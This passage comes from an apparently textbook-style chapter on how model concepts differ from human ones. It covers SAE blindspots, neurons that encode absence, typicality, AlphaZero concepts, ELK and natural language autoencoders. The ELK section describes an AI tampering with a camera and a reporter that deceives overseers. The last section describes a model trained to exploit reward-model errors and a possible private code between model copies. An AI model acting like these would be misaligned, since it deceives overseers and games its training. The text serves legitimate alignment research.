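A dictionary built for one model can also reveal blind spots in another. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 32,000 latents for DINOv2 to compare real pictures with generated ones. The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, which are all several years old and were trained on the LAION-5B collection of web images.

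The team took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and had each generator draw a picture from each caption. They ran the real and the generated pictures through DINOv2 and the dictionary, then compared the average activation of each latent k:

δ(k) = sigmoid(average in generated pictures − average in real pictures)

A δ of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 units of activation in either direction. They call both kinds "conceptual blindspots", so the term here refers to how often a concept appears, not to a distinction that the output ignores.

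They made the dictionary less dependent on the random seed by using an archetypal sparse autoencoder, in which every entry is a weighted average of real representations from the training data. However, this also ties the entries more closely to the pictures in that data.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. All four generators had trouble with plain white areas on documents, even when the caption mentioned them, but only Kandinsky left out pans. The researchers found no clear example of a concept that only one generator exaggerated. The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion versions were strongly correlated (0.82). Those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were less correlated with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46).

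Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to show larger gaps, which suggests that the generators were trained on too few examples of them. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human preferences brought the concepts in its pictures closer to those in the real ones.

A suppressed latent doesn't always mean that the generator can't draw the concept. Captions rarely mention everything in a picture, so a generator may leave out a bird feeder because the caption didn't mention one. Bohacek and colleagues found that vague captions explained some of the largest differences between individual pictures. Asking each generator directly for a bird feeder would be a simple way to check whether it can draw one.

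The dictionary can also cause measurement errors. If a more specific latent has absorbed "bird feeder", the general bird-feeder latent might not activate on a picture that clearly shows one. The dictionary also keeps only the strongest activations for each picture, so it can leave out an object when others are more prominent. These errors would cancel out if they were equally common in real and generated pictures, but the two may differ in style and composition.

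The method will also miss concepts that its encoder, DINOv2, represents poorly, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if DINOv2 gave nearly the same representation to hands with five and six fingers, the dictionary could not show that a generator draws too many fingers. The search for CLIP-blind pairs depends on a reference model in the same way. A sample of 10,000 pictures is also small for studying rare concepts, where the gaps seem to be largest.

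### Neurons that respond to absence

A latent or neuron may respond to the absence of something in the input. Researchers usually name it by the inputs that activate it most, which assumes that it responds to something present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with a positive connection from one concept and a negative connection from another. For example, a neuron for Irish setters might respond to a setter's coat, but less strongly if the picture also shows a spaniel's snout.

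By this definition, latent 6510 encodes the absence of "short", because it responds to words starting with S except "short". Training the autoencoder created that gap, whereas Hesse and colleagues looked for absences in the neurons of image classifiers themselves.

The researchers looked for the image patches that activated each neuron least, including values below zero. They had to measure activation before ReLU, which outputs zero for both strongly suppressed neurons and merely inactive ones. They then took the 100 pictures that activated each neuron most and pasted a patch into a corner of each picture. The table shows the average activation afterwards in three networks trained on ImageNet.

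| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches had little effect. The random patches also covered part of the picture and made it look unnatural, so those effects alone can't explain the drop. The difference between the two kinds of patches was much smaller in the third network, a vision transformer.

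In ResNet-50, neurons that responded to features of one class were often suppressed by features of similar classes. A neuron important for recognising border collies, for example, was suppressed by patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers inspected these cases by eye and didn't measure how common they were.

A model that treats a concept's absence as evidence can also stay biased after developers think they have removed the bias. In one medical dataset, benign skin lesions often appear next to a coloured patch, which models can use as a shortcut, as Sohoni and colleagues encountered with GEORGE. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. The usual correction discourages the model from treating a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues also discouraged it from treating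 a patch as evidence against a malignant lesion. The table shows the share of images each model classified correctly.

| Correction during training | Average, no patches | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Presence only | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

With only the usual correction, the model looked much better on images without patches, but it still missed 83% of the malignant lesions in images with a patch. It apparently still used the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. Adding the second correction reduced the miss rate to 57%.

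After Hesse and colleagues applied their method for removing the bias, adding a patch to images of malignant lesions still cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 43%, so much of the bias remained. They conclude that the method removes the bias, because the model's average accuracy on images without patches equals that of a model trained on unbiased data. But accuracy on those images doesn't measure how the model responds to a patch.

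## Where a model's concepts and human concepts differ

Researchers often judge a model's concepts by how well they match human ones. A mismatch can mean that the model ignores a distinction people make or that it uses a concept people don't have.

### Typical and untypical birds

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether more than 40 language models arrange words in the same way, using human ratings from three 1970s psychology studies. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

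They first clustered the items' embeddings with k-means and compared the clusters with the human categories. Their main measure was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for input-layer embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

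The models did much worse on typicality. For each item, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its name and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with the human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. BERT reached 0.38, but most models stayed below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently the two kinds of grouping summarise the items, using the sum of two costs:

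L = I(X;C) + β · (1/|X|) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖eᵢ − ē_c‖²

The first term is the information that a grouping keeps about individual items, as in the mushroom example. The second is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's embedding eᵢ and its group's average embedding ē_c. The weight β was 1, and a lower L counts as more efficient. Clusters from the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The paper concludes that language models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep categories that are less efficient but richer.

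This comparison favours the clusters because k-means works by reducing distortion. Suppose an embedding is a single number for how closely a word is associated with the sea: 0 for "robin", 1 for "bat", 4 for "penguin" and 5 for "seal". Sorting the four into birds and mammals gives a distortion of 4. K-means would group the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, giving a distortion of 0.25. Both groupings keep one bit, so L is 5 for the human categories and 1.25 for the clusters. The clusters would have the same lower, and therefore better, L if the numbers came from a person's own sense of what goes with the sea, so the result doesn't show that models compress more than people do. L also depends on the scale of the embeddings, since doubling every number quadruples the distortion and leaves the other term unchanged. The researchers found no significant correlation between L and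 scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20).

The low typicality correlations are harder to dismiss, but they depend on cosine similarity, which reduces two long rows of numbers to a single number. Typicality could lie along a direction that barely affects this number, as left and right did in CLIP's embeddings. A probe trained on the human ratings would be a better test of whether the models encode it. The correlations also vary by layer, and were weaker in the layers that agreed best with human category boundaries than in the input layer. In vision models, *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that the layer most like human behaviour varied markedly from one network to another. The evidence therefore shows that most of these models don't place typical birds closest to the word "bird", but they may still encode which birds are typical.

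The method also needs access to embeddings, so Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters. Researchers could ask a closed model to rate how typical different birds are, but its answers might reflect text about typicality in its training data rather than how it groups birds.

### The odd one out

In another common test, a person or model picks the odd one out of three pictures. The test works on closed models because it needs only their answers. If a model's representations are accessible, researchers can instead find the two pictures whose representations are most similar and count the third as the model's choice. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this test to compare vision models with people, then retrained the models to group pictures more as people do (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations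 across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

Levels is a new set of human judgements about pictures. Some questions compare pictures from very different categories, some compare pictures within one category, and some test where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as the majority of people. Guessing would score 33%. The last column shows the level of agreement among the people.

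| Kind of question | Models before retraining (%) | Models after retraining (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| At a category's boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Before retraining, the models were good at separating neighbouring categories and worst at judging broad ones, where one standard image classifier did hardly better than guessing. That classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The models did not organise their categories into larger ones such as "animal", so their difficulty was not simply that the categories were too coarse.

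Two closed models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before those were retrained. This suggests that adding a language model did not by itself produce human-like groupings, though newer models have since replaced both Gemini models.

### Retraining models on human similarity

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues built a teacher model to imitate them. They fitted a linear transformation to a large vision model's representations so that the model's choices resembled those in an existing collection of human odd-one-out judgements. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new questions, close to the maximum of about 66.7% that was possible given how inconsistently people answered. It then labelled many triplets of ImageNet pictures, giving each picture a probability of being the odd one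 out.

Other vision models learned to match these probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the teacher's probability for picture k, and qₖ is the probability from the model in training. The divergence is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives a fern a probability of 0.8, and a lizard and a frog 0.1 each. A model that gives all three pictures 1/3 has a divergence of about 0.46, and it can reduce this by moving the lizard closer to the frog or by moving the fern further from both.

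Retraining improved the broad judgements most. The models now matched the majority's choice more often than people matched one another, which is possible because a majority vote removes individual quirks. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad questions, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

The retrained models also made fewer errors on other tasks. When they learned each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose for every model on BREEDS, a group of benchmarks where the training and test pictures in a category come from different subgroups. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

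So changing how a model groups pictures can reduce its errors, including errors on subgroups absent from the training data. But most labels in these benchmarks are human categories, such as types of bird and kinds of scene, which a model should predict better if it groups pictures more as people do. The results don't show that grouping pictures this way would help with a distinction most people can't see, such as a subtle hip fracture. The retrained models also learned from both human judgements and a large vision model, and comparing the same model before and after retraining can't separate the two influences.

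### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

A model's concepts might improve human performance. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's representations for concepts that strong players didn't already have but could learn.

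AlphaZero chooses a move by examining possible continuations. The researchers compared its representations of positions in the continuation it preferred with those in a worse one, and looked for a direction v that consistently separates the two:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is a representation from the better continuation and z⁻ is one from the worse continuation. If z⁺ is (3, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 2), the direction (1, 0) satisfies the condition because 3 is greater than 1. Finding a direction that satisfies many such conditions and uses few of the network's numbers is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably without anyone first naming the concept or labelling examples of it.

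Schut and colleagues tested whether each direction was useful for teaching. They picked chess positions that strongly expressed it, trained a weaker version of the network on them, and checked whether that version then chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to remove concepts that human play already expressed well. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original directions.

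Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

In their 2025 abstract, Schut and colleagues call this small study preliminary and a proof of concept. All four players went through the learning phase, so some of the improvement may come from practice with unusual positions or from differences in difficulty between the two tests. If a test had 16 positions, a gain of 6 percentage points would be one more correct answer. The paper also describes a case in which a player failed to learn the concept.

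The filters also limit what the experiment can show about concepts that people can't learn. They kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and the grandmasters could learn at least some of these too. Many of the rejected directions may be noise, but others may be concepts that AlphaZero uses and that neither a weaker network nor a person could learn from a few examples.

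### Asking about a concept the model may not have

A chess player can test a new concept by seeing whether it helps to win games, but it's harder to learn from a model when nobody can check what it has learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and people watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system has to account for the tampering, so information about it must be somewhere inside the system.

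Training an additional part of the network, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" may not solve the problem. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator converts the system's own picture of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would deceive a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. Jayabahu's truth probe had the same ambiguity, because its training labels couldn't separate the true value from the answer the game called for.

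Translation is easy if the system has a concept that matches the one in the question, but it may not have one. A person might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the system records what is at each point in space. No single part of the system represents the diamond's location, although a reporter could work it out by checking every point. The problem of finding how the system's concepts correspond to a person's is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to describe the world.

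Other mismatches could be much harder to translate. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-term social predictions from principles that never refer to what individual people believe or want. If a supervisor asked it what a particular person wants, none of the system's concepts would correspond directly to the question. A translation might still exist, but it could be so complicated that training would produce the human simulator first. The mismatches that worry them most involve computations that a person wouldn't recognise as concepts at all.

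Training that favours the less complicated reporter might not always select the translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size as the AI system grows, while the translator may have to keep growing. As an invented example, suppose a human simulator takes a million parameters, and a translator takes 10,000 if the system represents solid objects, 300,000 if it represents molecules, and 5 million if it represents physical fields. A penalty on complexity would then select the translator in the first two cases and the simulator in the last.

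Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing a reporter's answers across similar cases. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but a person can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a person. But a more sophisticated simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent.

These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible system on which it would fail, so they show that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, not that it will usually fail. They grant that language models may mostly use human concepts, and were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

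*ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human ontology* proposes removing the mismatch by making the system pass its understanding through human concepts before it predicts the video. A reporter that only simulated a person would lose information and make the predictions worse, so training would favour honest translation. The proposal assumes that human concepts can carry everything the system needs. If the system predicts better with concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero may, it would have to either predict less well or hide the extra information in its answers.

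### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Ontology identification will be much easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, the structure of the world leads very different learners to roughly the same concepts as people. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure predict most of its effects on things outside the box, so any learner with limited memory has a reason to discover temperature. The hypothesis doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorem, which counts all properties equally, because it gives more weight to properties that help with prediction.

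*MAME* (2026) explains a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Some of the best evidence for shared concepts comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people, so the game itself must favor them. But these matches don't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts lack a human counterpart, and the later study of grandmasters suggests that some do.

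Shani and colleagues found that language models agree with human categories, but this is weaker evidence because the models learn from text by people who already use those categories. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that learn from which words occur together, agreed with the human categories about as well as modern language models did. The categories therefore seem easy to recover from the way people use words, which doesn't show that a learner without human text would find them.

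The evidence from vision is mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models with different training objectives had quite different similarity structures, which became much more alike only after all the models were retrained with the same teacher. This is evidence against the idea that photographs alone lead every learner to the same concepts. *MAME*, a study of metamers (different images that look the same to an observer), found that people and models agreed well on high-level features of images but less well on low-level ones. It suggests this is partly because the first layer of ResNet-50 responds poorly to gradual changes across a picture.

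These results fit a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which different learners share many concepts but organise them differently and have some of their own. Shared concepts would help with ontology identification but would not solve it. Even if a model shared 95% of a supervisor's concepts, the supervisor might need to ask about something in the remaining 5%, such as a new way of tampering with a camera.

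### Describing representations in words

A language model might be able to do some of this translation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that they developed at Anthropic. It uses two networks, both starting as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a representation h and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure by the fraction of variance explained:

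FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

AR(z) is the reconstruction from the description, and h̄ is the average representation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the description to make sense to a person. Two copies of a model could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. During later training, they also penalised large changes in the verbaliser's behaviour. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly, so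 most of the useful information was in their ordinary meaning.

The method can express a general concept that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lacks. In one test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. Agents using the method's written descriptions could identify that idea, even without access to the model's training data.

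This success may come partly from the verbaliser's own training. It started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on documents about the supposed errors, so it could have reproduced information from them when given a related representation. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from a later layer often mentioned particular errors but not the general idea.

Editing a description gives more direct evidence that the description reflects something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into representations and added the difference to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines were odd.

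The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs that way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test with other methods.

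Asking direct questions doesn't avoid the problem. The researchers also trained versions that answer questions about a representation, such as what language a text is in. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and the models sometimes made up answers and stated them confidently. A question also hints at what to say, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence that the representation concerns Russian.

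The verbaliser is also limited by the words available to it. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but some may be information that doesn't fit into a description of about 500 tokens or that no familiar phrase expresses. The researchers give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other tools might detect even though the model can't put it into words. The verbaliser may also replace a concept that has no name with the nearest familiar one, and a reader couldn't easily tell. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching AlphaZero's concepts through chess positions, so the grandmasters could learn them without needing names for them.
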